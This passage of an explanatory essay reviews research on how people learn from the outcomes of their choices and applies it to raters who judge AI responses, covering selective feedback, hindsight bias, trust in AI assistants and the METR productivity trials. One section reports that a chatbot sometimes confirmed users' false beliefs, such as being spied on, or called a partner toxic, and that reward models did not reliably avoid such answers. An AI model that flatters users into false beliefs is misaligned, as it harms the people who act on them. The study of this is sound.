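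A different goal was enough to correct false beliefs in this task, but hiring unsuitable people in order to learn is much more expensive outside a laboratory.

### When filled-in outcomes teach the truth

People can sometimes learn the base rate correctly without seeing any outcomes. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) showed three participants a cloud of flickering dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right. Trials came in blocks of 15 to 42. In each block, rightward motion made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the trials, so one direction was always more common. Participants knew the possible percentages but not which one applied.

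On every trial, participants reported the direction they saw and how confident they were. They also reported which direction they thought the block favored, and how sure they were of that. They didn't find out whether any single answer was right. They learned the block's base rate and their overall score only at the end of the block, and the next block had a new base rate.

Participants gradually leaned toward the more common direction and became more accurate and confident. When the dots were ambiguous, it helped to know that they had mostly been moving right in that block. Confident decisions usually changed participants' beliefs about the block more than near-guesses did.

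Zylberberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which people do two things that constructivist coding leaves out. They weight each trial by how clear it was, and they avoid counting their existing belief as new evidence.

Suppose the dots alone make rightward motion 70% likely, and the participant expects a 57% chance of rightward motion from the earlier trials. The participant should combine the two to decide about this trial, which gives roughly 75%, but should use the 70% to update their belief about the block. Otherwise, their belief that rightward motion is common would make this trial look more rightward, which would then seem to confirm the belief. The researchers call the 70% counterfactual confidence, because it is how confident the participant would be if both directions were equally common.

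To see how the weights work, compare a block in which 80% of trials go right with one in which 20% do. The first kind of block would produce the evidence on this trial more often, by a ratio of:

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.62 / 0.38 ≈ 1.6

If the dots had made rightward motion 95% likely, the ratio would be about 3.3. If they had left it at 50%, the ratio would be 1, and the trial wouldn't change the participant's belief.

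An engineer could do something similar with discarded patches. Instead of recording all 50 as failures, the engineer would count each as 30% of a working patch, which adds up to 15. By adding the 35 successful merges, the engineer would get the correct total of 50 working patches out of 100 without running any of the discarded ones.

This only works if the 30% is accurate. The dots carried information about their direction, and the participants could read it. Raters can't count on that. If the engineer is wrong about what causes the double charges, every outcome they imagine for a discarded patch will contain the same mistake. By keeping careful track of outcomes, people who can already tell good cases from bad can learn how common the good ones are, but they can't find out this way whether their judgment of each case is sound.

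It isn't clear why people tracked uncertainty so well with the dots and apparently not with the companies. Reporting their confidence on every trial may have encouraged participants in the dot experiment to track their uncertainty. That experiment also had only three participants, and human vision is good at judging motion, so we shouldn't expect the same skill from people who judge patches or applicants.

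### What happens to confidence

Einhorn and Hogarth expected that people who get feedback only on what they accept would become confident in their poor judgment. Elwin and colleagues found that such people made decisions about as good as those of people with full feedback, but both claims can be true.

The engineer who remembers every discarded patch as a failure can become a slightly worse judge while every sign available to them suggests improvement. When the engineer merges half of 100 patches, 35 merges succeed and all 50 rejections seem correct, so the engineer appears to be right 85 times but is actually right 70 times. After the engineer becomes stricter and merges only a third, 25 merges succeed and 67 rejections seem correct, so the apparent total rises to 92 while the true total falls to 67. The success rate of merged patches also rises, from 70% to 76%.

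This calculation shows how confidence could rise, but there is little experimental evidence that people actually feel more confident. The main findings of the accept-or-reject experiments concern decisions and beliefs about the base rate, not how sure participants felt. Stewart and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect overconfidence about cases without feedback, but they infer this from a simulation. Ghaffarzadegan goes further and concludes that selective feedback always leads to overconfidence. However, "confidence" in that simulation is a setting for how many rejections the simulated person assumes were right. A high setting can reproduce what people did, but this doesn't show that they felt confident.

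Zylberberg and colleagues measured confidence on every trial, and it rose along with accuracy. But their participants saw the same kind of evidence whichever direction they chose, and got no outcome for either. So people can become more confident for good reasons without feedback, but the study didn't test what happens when they see the outcomes of only the cases they accept.

Selective feedback may not raise confidence in every kind of decision. People who assume that the cases they rejected would have failed come to believe that good cases are rare. This should make them more confident in their rejections but less confident in any new case they accept. If so, asking only about confidence in accepted cases could miss most of the overconfidence, or even make people look cautious.

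The researchers in the original experiment could have settled much of this by asking participants, after the 60 test decisions, how many they thought they had got right, separately for the companies they accepted and those they rejected. If the selective-feedback group had given higher estimates than the full-feedback group but done no better, that would have been direct evidence for Einhorn and Hogarth's prediction.

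False confidence could do harm later even if it doesn't affect current decisions. Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues link people's confidence to how they seek and use feedback while learning (*Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*). An engineer who believes they are right 92% of the time has little reason to test a patch they rejected, although that would be the most useful check.

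Preference raters can't become too strict, but they could still become overconfident. A rater who assumes the rejected response would have failed will count every success as a right choice, even when either response would have worked.

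## What do people assume about the option they passed over?

When people choose between two options and see how their choice turned out, they tend to assume that the other option would have done the opposite, so they think less of it after a success and more of it after a failure. This differs from constructivist coding, in which people store the result they expected when they chose.

### The paintings experiment

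Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, gave people a task very close to a preference rater's. Participants played art dealers. From each pair of paintings, they picked the one they thought would make more money at an auction and wrote down their reasons. After making all their choices, they learned the auction results for only the paintings they had chosen. The instructions didn't suggest any link between the results of two paintings in a pair.

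Participants then chose between new pairs of paintings for a bonus. When a pair contained two paintings they had chosen earlier, one profitable and one not, they picked the profitable one 92% of the time. Other pairs contained two paintings they had passed over, one in favor of a profitable painting and the other in favor of an unprofitable one. Participants didn't know how either passed-over painting had done, so they should have had no preference on average. But they picked the one they had passed over for a profitable painting only 43% of the time.

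The largest of the five experiments had 235 participants, who also guessed at the end whether each painting had made a profit. This is how often they said yes:

| Result of the chosen painting | Chosen painting | Passed-over painting from the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 95% | 39% |
| No profit | 14% | 54% |

The 15-point difference in the last column is small compared with what people learned from results they saw, but the same pattern appeared in all five experiments, which had 612 participants. It held when Biderman and Shohamy varied how much money was at stake, and when they told participants that one artist had painted both pictures in some pairs, even though this might suggest that the two pictures would do about equally well.

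Few participants seem to have followed a deliberate rule. When asked about their strategy, 22 of the 235 said they had assumed that if their chosen painting made no profit, the other one probably did. The effect remained without these 22 people, though it was slightly weaker.

Biderman and Shohamy think that comparing two options links them in memory as rivals, so that learning about one changes the value of the other. When people merely see two things together, a reward for one usually makes them like the other more. Consistent with this explanation, participants who better remembered which paintings had appeared together showed a stronger effect. Participants also remembered 75% of the pairs in which they guessed opposite results, compared with 68% of the pairs in which they guessed the same result.

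This evidence is only correlational, and one of the experiments weakens it somewhat. Showing a pair six times instead of twice improved people's memory of it but did not strengthen the effect. People probably have to remember the rejected option to revise their opinion of it, but it isn't clear that remembering it better makes them revise that opinion more.

The design also encouraged people to remember the pairs, since they saw each one repeatedly and had to give reasons. Biderman and Shohamy leave open whether the effect would appear with less careful choices or immediate results. An engineer who studies two patches, merges one and learns the result weeks later is much like the dealers. A contractor who clicks through hundreds of pairs a week may not remember the rejected responses.

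### When a success counts against the other response

For some pairs, the dealers' inference would be correct. If patch A fails to stop the double charges, the likely cause is browsers resending requests, which patch B handles well, so the engineer has good reason to think better of B. The inference works here because the two patches rely on different explanations of the bug.

More often, the two patches will succeed or fail together. Suppose 80% of patches work, the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, and the engineer picks at random. The rejected patch would then work in 90% of pairs where the chosen one works, but in only 40% of pairs where the chosen one fails. An engineer who thinks like the art dealers would adjust their estimate of the rejected patch in the wrong direction after every result.

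Taken to the extreme, the dealers' inference means that exactly one patch in each pair works. An engineer who believed this would mistake their visible success rate for their choice accuracy. If pairs are in fact independent, the size of the mistake depends on the assistant:

| Base rate | Real choice accuracy | What the engineer sees and believes | Error in the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 30 points too high |
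| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 20 points too low |
| 30% | 100% | 51% | 49 points too low |

The dealers were much less extreme than this, but the table shows why the inference doesn't always make raters think better of their own judgment. When the assistant is good, most results are successes, and each one seems to confirm the engineer's judgment. But even an excellent judge would keep feeling that they should have picked the other patch if the assistant were bad, because most results would be failures.

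The inference could also affect which kinds of patch an engineer is willing to try. An engineer who always prefers browser patches gets no results for server patches, but may still think less of server patches whenever a browser patch works and more of them whenever one fails. The failures might eventually persuade the engineer to try a server patch, which would weaken the hot stove effect. But if browser patches usually work, the engineer's opinion of server patches will probably get worse even though none has failed.

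### Seeing both results

If raters were shown what the rejected response would have done, they would no longer have to guess, but people don't seem to weigh the results of the chosen and rejected responses evenly.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between two symbols, each of which paid off some of the time. One group of 20 saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and another group of 20 saw both results. The researchers assumed that people keep a running value for each symbol and correct it after each result:

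new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

A higher learning rate means a result changes the person's opinion more. The researchers estimated separate rates for results better and worse than expected. People who saw only the chosen symbol's results learned more from the good ones. People who saw both symbols' results did the same for the chosen symbol, but learned more from bad results for the other one. This pattern is called choice-confirmation bias because people give more weight to results that support their choice.

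Suppose an engineer values browser and server patches equally, at 0.5, and has a learning rate of 0.4 for results that support a choice and 0.2 for results that go against it. The engineer picks a browser patch, which works, and sees that the server patch would have failed. The values move to 0.7 for browser patches and 0.3 for server patches. The engineer then picks another browser patch, which fails, and sees that the server patch would have worked. The values move to 0.56 and 0.44, so the engineer still favors browser patches, although each kind has succeeded once and failed once. Someone with a learning rate of 0.3 for all results would end at 0.455 and 0.545, slightly preferring server patches because the latest result counts most.

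Some of this apparent bias may just be habit, because people who tend to repeat their choices whatever the results can look as if they are learning unevenly. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated learners who had this habit but treated all results equally. The standard analysis found a bias in them, even when it was meant to allow for habit. In one common version of the task, the false bias took around 7,000 choices to disappear, and most experiments have only 200 to 400.

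Vidal-Perez and colleagues then applied a stricter test to ten published experiments. Only five showed a significant bias on one measure, and four on a second, but the bias was clear when all ten were taken together. The experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people saw the results of both options showed a significant bias on both measures, while the one in which they saw only the result of the option they chose showed it on neither. An earlier reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), pooled nine experiments with 363 people and also found that allowing for habit made the bias smaller but didn't remove it. The bias seems to be real, but many published estimates are probably too large.

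People may judge results more even-handedly when they didn't make the choice themselves. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments in which about a hundred participants sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option the experimenters picked. They gave extra weight to good results only after free choices. A colleague who didn't choose the patch might therefore interpret its results better, though the experiments didn't test that.

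The same researchers found in simulations that choice-confirmation bias improved performance on their tasks, because it strengthened choices that were mostly good. So the bias doesn't necessarily make people choose worse. It is more worrying when a rater's first preference is wrong, because it gives less weight to the results that could correct that preference.

### Confidence and the use of feedback

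Feedback also can't help people who give it little attention, and confident people tend to give it less. Ben Yehuda and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 25 people in the final analysis. Participants had to learn which of two pictures went with the left mouse button and which with the right. After each answer they saw a happy or unhappy face, which they knew was accurate 75% of the time. Only two rules were possible, so evidence against one was evidence for the other.

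People's accuracy leveled off after a few trials, but their confidence kept rising for about four more. As it rose, misleading bad news lowered it less. Some of this is reasonable, since a person with good evidence for a rule should suspect that an unhappy face is one of the inaccurate ones. But participants discounted the feedback too much, updating their beliefs on average as if it were only 60% reliable. Someone who is 80% sure of a rule and sees an unhappy face should drop to 57%, but would drop only to 73% if they treated the face as 60% reliable.

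In the third experiment, participants earned three points for a correct answer, lost three for a wrong one, and could give up two to see the feedback. The time at which their confidence leveled off predicted when they stopped requesting feedback, but the time at which their accuracy leveled off did not once the researchers controlled for confidence.

Ben Yehuda and colleagues consider it useful that people stop checking feedback once they are confident, because someone who already knows the answer gains little from more of it. Their participants were right more than 90% of the time by that point, so most of their confidence was deserved. An engineer who is confident because the assistant is good would probably stop checking just as readily, without having learned to choose between responses.

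Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested how long a mistaken idea can last when people see plenty of accurate feedback. Their problem is equivalent to finding the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, when the disease affects 15% of people and the test is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 people, 12 are sick and test positive, and 17 are healthy and test positive, so the answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%. Many people say 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is.

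Participants faced the problem for 200 rounds and learned the truth about each case, with a record of all past results on the screen. Their average answer for a positive test began at 64%. Other groups got an extra message or summary, or never learned the 15% and 80% figures:

| What participants received | Average answer after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Both figures and the results | 54% |
| The same, plus a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 42% |
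| The same as the first group, plus a running summary of the results | 44% |
| Only the results | 46% |
| Only the results, plus a running summary | 41% |

People who had the figures thought they could work out the answer, so they learned less from the results. In another version, participants could lock in their answer at any point and stop looking at results. Half of those with the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without. Esponda and colleagues attribute the slow learning about equally to overconfidence in the first answer and to inattention.

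The engineer's theory about impatient customers could have the same effect as the misused figures. It already explains which patch should win, so the engineer may not bother to count how often it does. Telling the engineer bluntly that their choices have often been wrong might help more than showing them another hundred results. But somebody has to know how the rejected patches would have done to say this truthfully.

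### How a known result changes the judgment

Knowing a result can also change what people remember thinking beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew what had happened gave that outcome a higher probability than people who didn't. They were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them, and they overestimated the probability they would have given the outcome without it.

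Researchers have since found hindsight bias in many settings, and warning people about it does little to prevent it, but direct replications of the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful one, which had 890 participants in the relevant study.

Hindsight bias would make it hard for raters to notice that they are badly calibrated. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure of every choice but right about only 60% of them. If the engineer later remembers doubting the choices that went wrong, they will think they were much better calibrated than they were. They may conclude that they should trust their doubts more, when they had no such doubts at the time.

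Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

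In related experiments, when asked, people said that outcomes shouldn't affect ratings of decision quality, but outcomes still affected their own ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, found this effect again.

Baron and Hershey also found that when people judged decisions about gambles, they thought better of the decision maker's reasoning if the option not chosen turned out badly. Full feedback, which shows a rater both results, therefore gives them two chance outcomes that they could mistake for evidence of skill.

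A result is still useful evidence about the patch itself. If the double charges continue after the engineer merges A, the developer should probably lower A's score, however sensible it looked. But that doesn't mean the engineer chose A for a bad reason or should choose differently next time. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes can properly change a decision maker's beliefs about probabilities, but only over a series of similar decisions.

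Suppose browser patches work 60% of the time and server patches 70%, independently of each other. An engineer tries one of each and sees both results. Only the browser patch works in 18% of such pairs, and only the server patch in 28%. So when just one patch works, it is the less reliable kind 39% of the time. If the engineer instead tries 100 pairs and counts the successes, browser patches come out ahead only about 6% of the time.

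### Recording confidence first and scoring cases together

A rater can guard against hindsight bias by writing down the choice, the reason and a probability before learning any result. To reduce the influence of luck, the rater can wait to look at the results until there are enough to score together. The summaries that helped Esponda's participants are indirect evidence for waiting, since those participants had already seen every result one at a time.

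A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over all cases. Lower scores are better. Here is how it treats an engineer who is right on 60 of 100 decisive pairs:

| Confidence on every pair | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.28 |

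The engineer who claims 80% scores worse than one who puts 50% on everything, even though both made the same choices. The score reveals overconfidence that a single result could not. But 100 pairs still leave considerable uncertainty, because chance alone typically moves the number of right choices by about five.

If the engineer sees only how the merged patch turns out, they can check their forecast that it would work, but not their forecast that it would work better than the one they rejected. Even with careful records, they can become well calibrated about whether merged patches will work while remaining badly calibrated about whether they chose the better patch.

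### Considering the case for both answers

Another possible remedy is to make people think about why the other response might be right before they choose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people who judged answers from an AI system. Each person got four difficult questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its own answer was right on three of the four questions.

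Participants made an initial guess, then questioned an older OpenAI model before answering again. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This group's final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, more often than either group.

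Reading both arguments made people more skeptical of the AI, including when it was right. They moved less toward its answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that second comparison. But their Brier scores were about 14% worse than the other group's. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group mostly deferred to the AI with high confidence, which improves scores when the AI is right three times out of four.

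Whether this is a good trade depends on which mistakes matter most. A developer who uses raters to find an AI system's errors might accept worse overall calibration to catch more of them. But the participants judged an AI's answers to factual questions and received no results between questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether considering both sides would help raters learn from consequences.

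A second study gave people much more time to find evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after seeing the AI's answer. Their research made the freelancers more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group paid $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not it settled the question.

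Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen it, and two scored lower than nearly all of those freelancers. With only ten people, this could easily be chance, but it would be worth testing whether some raters do better when they look for evidence before seeing the answer they have to check.

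## What do people who act on AI output learn from the results?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who compare AI responses choose better after seeing the results of the responses they chose. Such an experiment would need pairs of responses with known outcomes, such as patches that researchers had already run on a copy of the shop. Raters would choose a patch from each pair and then, depending on their group, see no outcomes, only the outcome of the patch they chose, or both outcomes. All the raters would then judge new pairs without feedback and say how sure they were of each choice.

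Researchers who study how people use AI advice rarely tell them the outcomes of their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which gave participants this feedback. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on related tasks and from people who used AI in their own lives and work.

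### When one result reveals both

The closest study to a direct test, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), is about identifying authorship. In it, 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. They said which text the person had written and how confident they were. One randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they were right, while the other group got their results only at the end.

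People who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better calibrated. People without it made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Feedback largely removed this problem.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust an AI assistant. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest. The fifth conversation tested how well the assistant could still persuade them.

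When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and on the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they relied no more on the right assistant (38%) than on the wrong one (48%). Participants tended to trust an assistant from the start, and trusted it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

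So people can learn from results about AI output, and fairly quickly. But in both studies exactly one of the two options was right, so every pair was decisive and feedback on the chosen option also revealed the outcome of the other. The art dealers assumed that the option they passed over had the opposite outcome, which would have been correct every time in these studies. An engineer who hears that patch A works, by contrast, can't conclude that patch B would have failed.

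The assistants were also unusually easy to tell apart. Four results are plenty to distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. But if one were right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the better one would score higher over four questions only about 60% of the time.

### What users regret and what they go on believing

Some users tell a chatbot what happened after they followed its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They were studying disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

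The study used two sets of conversations. In the first, 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer still. The ratings came from the second set, more than 500,000 interactions between late 2024 and late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

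A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. In moderate and severe cases, the model also checked for signs that the risk had come true, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

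The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the baseline, which is the share across all the rated interactions:

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Thumbs-up where the risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up where it had come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's colleagues are spying on them | Above baseline | Above baseline |
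| Value judgments | Claude declares a user's partner toxic | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to an ex, and the user sends it unchanged | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Some errors probably produce clearer results than others. A message gets a reply, and users who sent Claude's words to partners, relatives or exes described quarrels and rejections. Some said the message hadn't sounded like them. Someone who believes they are under surveillance gets no such reply and can read almost any event as further proof.

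Some of these users lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble because of their false beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs. To learn from a bad result, a person has to connect it with the answer that caused it. The engineer will notice if customers still pay twice after the merge, because the patch was meant to fix that. If the patch also makes some customers give up on their orders, the engineer may think it was just a slow month.

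The classification may produce part of this pattern. The model often identified a distorted action or value judgment from the user's expressed regret, and people who regret taking advice rarely give it a thumbs-up. A user whose message went well would leave no such sign. Similarly, thanking Claude for opening their eyes was one sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and grateful people give good ratings. We therefore can't infer from the ratings how often people regret using Claude's scripts, or how much the consequences changed anyone's opinion. It is safer to conclude that some users recognized these errors after acting on them, while most of those who acted on false beliefs did not.

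Ratings also depend on who chooses to rate. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote, and 60 are glad they did. If one in 20 of those 60 rates the conversation, and one in four of the other 40 does, there will be 3 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Only 23% of the ratings will be positive, although 60% of the users are happy. The bias could also go the other way, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and that regret often goes unrecorded.

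Nor did anyone rate an alternative, such as a gentler draft of the same message.

If developers train on such ratings, they could reward the errors that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They had Claude generate 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model didn't favor these answers as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't reliably avoid them either.

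### Second ratings without a comparison group

Thumbs data contains one rating per conversation, so it can't show anyone changing their mind. BITE, the browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, can, because it asks for a second rating later. Its eight users rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, and most of the changes were for the worse, not just those in trust:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
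|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance alone. Only trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is only slightly below. If only chance were involved, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

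The p-value for clarity is 0.068, but it would be tiny if 29 independent ratings had all moved the same way. The test probably compared each participant's average instead, and only a few of the eight participants changed their clarity ratings at all. That would be the right way to do the test, but it means the whole table is based on very few people.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, had to look up a confusing step on YouTube, and ended up with less food than expected. Another confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, until one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Only the first participant learned from a consequence, since the second learned from a colleague's correction, which could have come before any harm was done. Both had reason to trust the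 chatbot less, but neither saw a second answer to the same question, so they had no direct evidence about which answer to prefer.

Some participants may have become more critical simply because the study kept asking them questions. One said the repeated surveys made them notice how readily the chatbot praised them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also note that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias or changed expectations.

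People change their answers even when they have learned nothing new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, without showing them what happened to either patient. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

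Some of these changes were systematic. Many participants gradually relied more on the few features they cared about most, perhaps because they were working out what they really thought, or because they were tired. So ratings can also drift in a consistent direction without any consequences to explain it.

An engineer could mistake random changes of mind for learning. Suppose the engineer is right on 60 of 100 decisive pairs, judges them all again later, and reverses 15% of the choices at random. This corrects six errors and introduces nine, so accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. If the engineer remembers only the six corrections, judging the pairs again will seem to have helped.

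To find out what consequences add, researchers would need a control group that rates the same responses again after the same delay, but without seeing any consequences:

effect of consequences = change in the group that saw them − change in the group that didn't

If 25% of choices change in the first group and 15% in the second, consequences account for the ten-percentage-point difference. Researchers would still have to check whether those extra changes were improvements. BITE had no comparison group, so we can't tell from its results how much of the fall in trust came from acting on the answers.

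### How much time did AI save?

People who regularly use AI at work might seem better placed to learn whether it helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025, with tools that newer ones have since overtaken. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

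Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their estimate moved only four of the 43 percentage points needed to make it accurate.

The developers misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. They seem to have known how long each task actually took, because the 19% figure comes from times they reported themselves. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes. Finishing the task doesn't contradict this belief, because the developer did it only once. Working with AI is the chosen option here, and nobody sees the result of the rejected option, working without it.

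The coin flips gave each developer a fair but imprecise comparison. An average developer completed about eight tasks with AI and eight without. Even if task times typically differed from the average by only 50%, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups' averages by about 25% of the average task time. Each developer would therefore have had trouble noticing a 19% slowdown, even by comparing the two averages. METR could detect it by combining all the developers' tasks and adjusting for how long they had expected each one to take.

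The picture has changed since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these results, in which a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
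| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR calls the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

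This could hide much of the benefit. If AI cuts completion time by 4% on the tasks developers submit and by 50% on equally long tasks they hold back, and they hold back one task in five, the true average saving is about 13%. Still, developers held these tasks back because they expected AI to help a lot, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

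Developers who always use AI get no new evidence about how long their work takes without it. They have to rely on memories of older tasks, done when their skills may have been different.

Their own estimates have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, which would cut the time for a task by two thirds. Respondents gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

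METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made them more realistic, much as being told bluntly that their answer was wrong helped participants in the study by Esponda and colleagues. But METR's staff may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less.

The survey's respondents weren't in either trial, so we can't check their estimates against measured times. As far as METR knew in May 2026, only its 2025 trial had compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same group.

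A September 2026 trial could have provided another comparison, but the researchers didn't ask the necessary question. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers three design tasks. Half of each group could use Figma Make, a tool that creates designs from written instructions. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool.

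The exit survey covered how usable participants found Figma, how good they thought their designs were and how often they used AI, but not how much time they thought the tool had saved. Each participant did the tasks either with the tool or without it, so they could only have guessed how long they would have taken the other way. Participants did rate the difficulty of each task, and these ratings roughly matched the times. Product managers saved the most time with the tool and also found the tasks easier with it, while designers saved less time and found the tasks about equally hard either way. Only the researchers could make these comparisons, because they were between different people.

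## Do simulated consequences give raters better feedback?

Simulated consequences can make ratings much more useful for training an AI system, at least when the consequences are easy to work out. Nobody seems to have tested whether simulated consequences also teach raters to choose better. The main experiments measured how well the trained AI systems served people, not how well the raters judged new responses afterwards.

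Simulation could show the engineer what both patches would do before the shop merges either one. Liang and colleagues used this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

### From a conversation to a hindsight rating

In their main example, a chatbot helps customers of an online shop choose a product. The method has five steps:

1. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. The customer can't see the products' features, and sometimes can't see their prices, but the chatbot has most of this information.
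2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying anything.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer judges the chatbot's service, taking the outcome into account.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it earns better judgments.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played every customer in the training. It talked to the chatbots, decided what to buy, and picked which of two shops had given better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two smaller models that served as chatbots. As a baseline, they trained the same models on comparisons made right after the conversation, before any outcome. They call this baseline RLHF, although an AI model did the rating there too.

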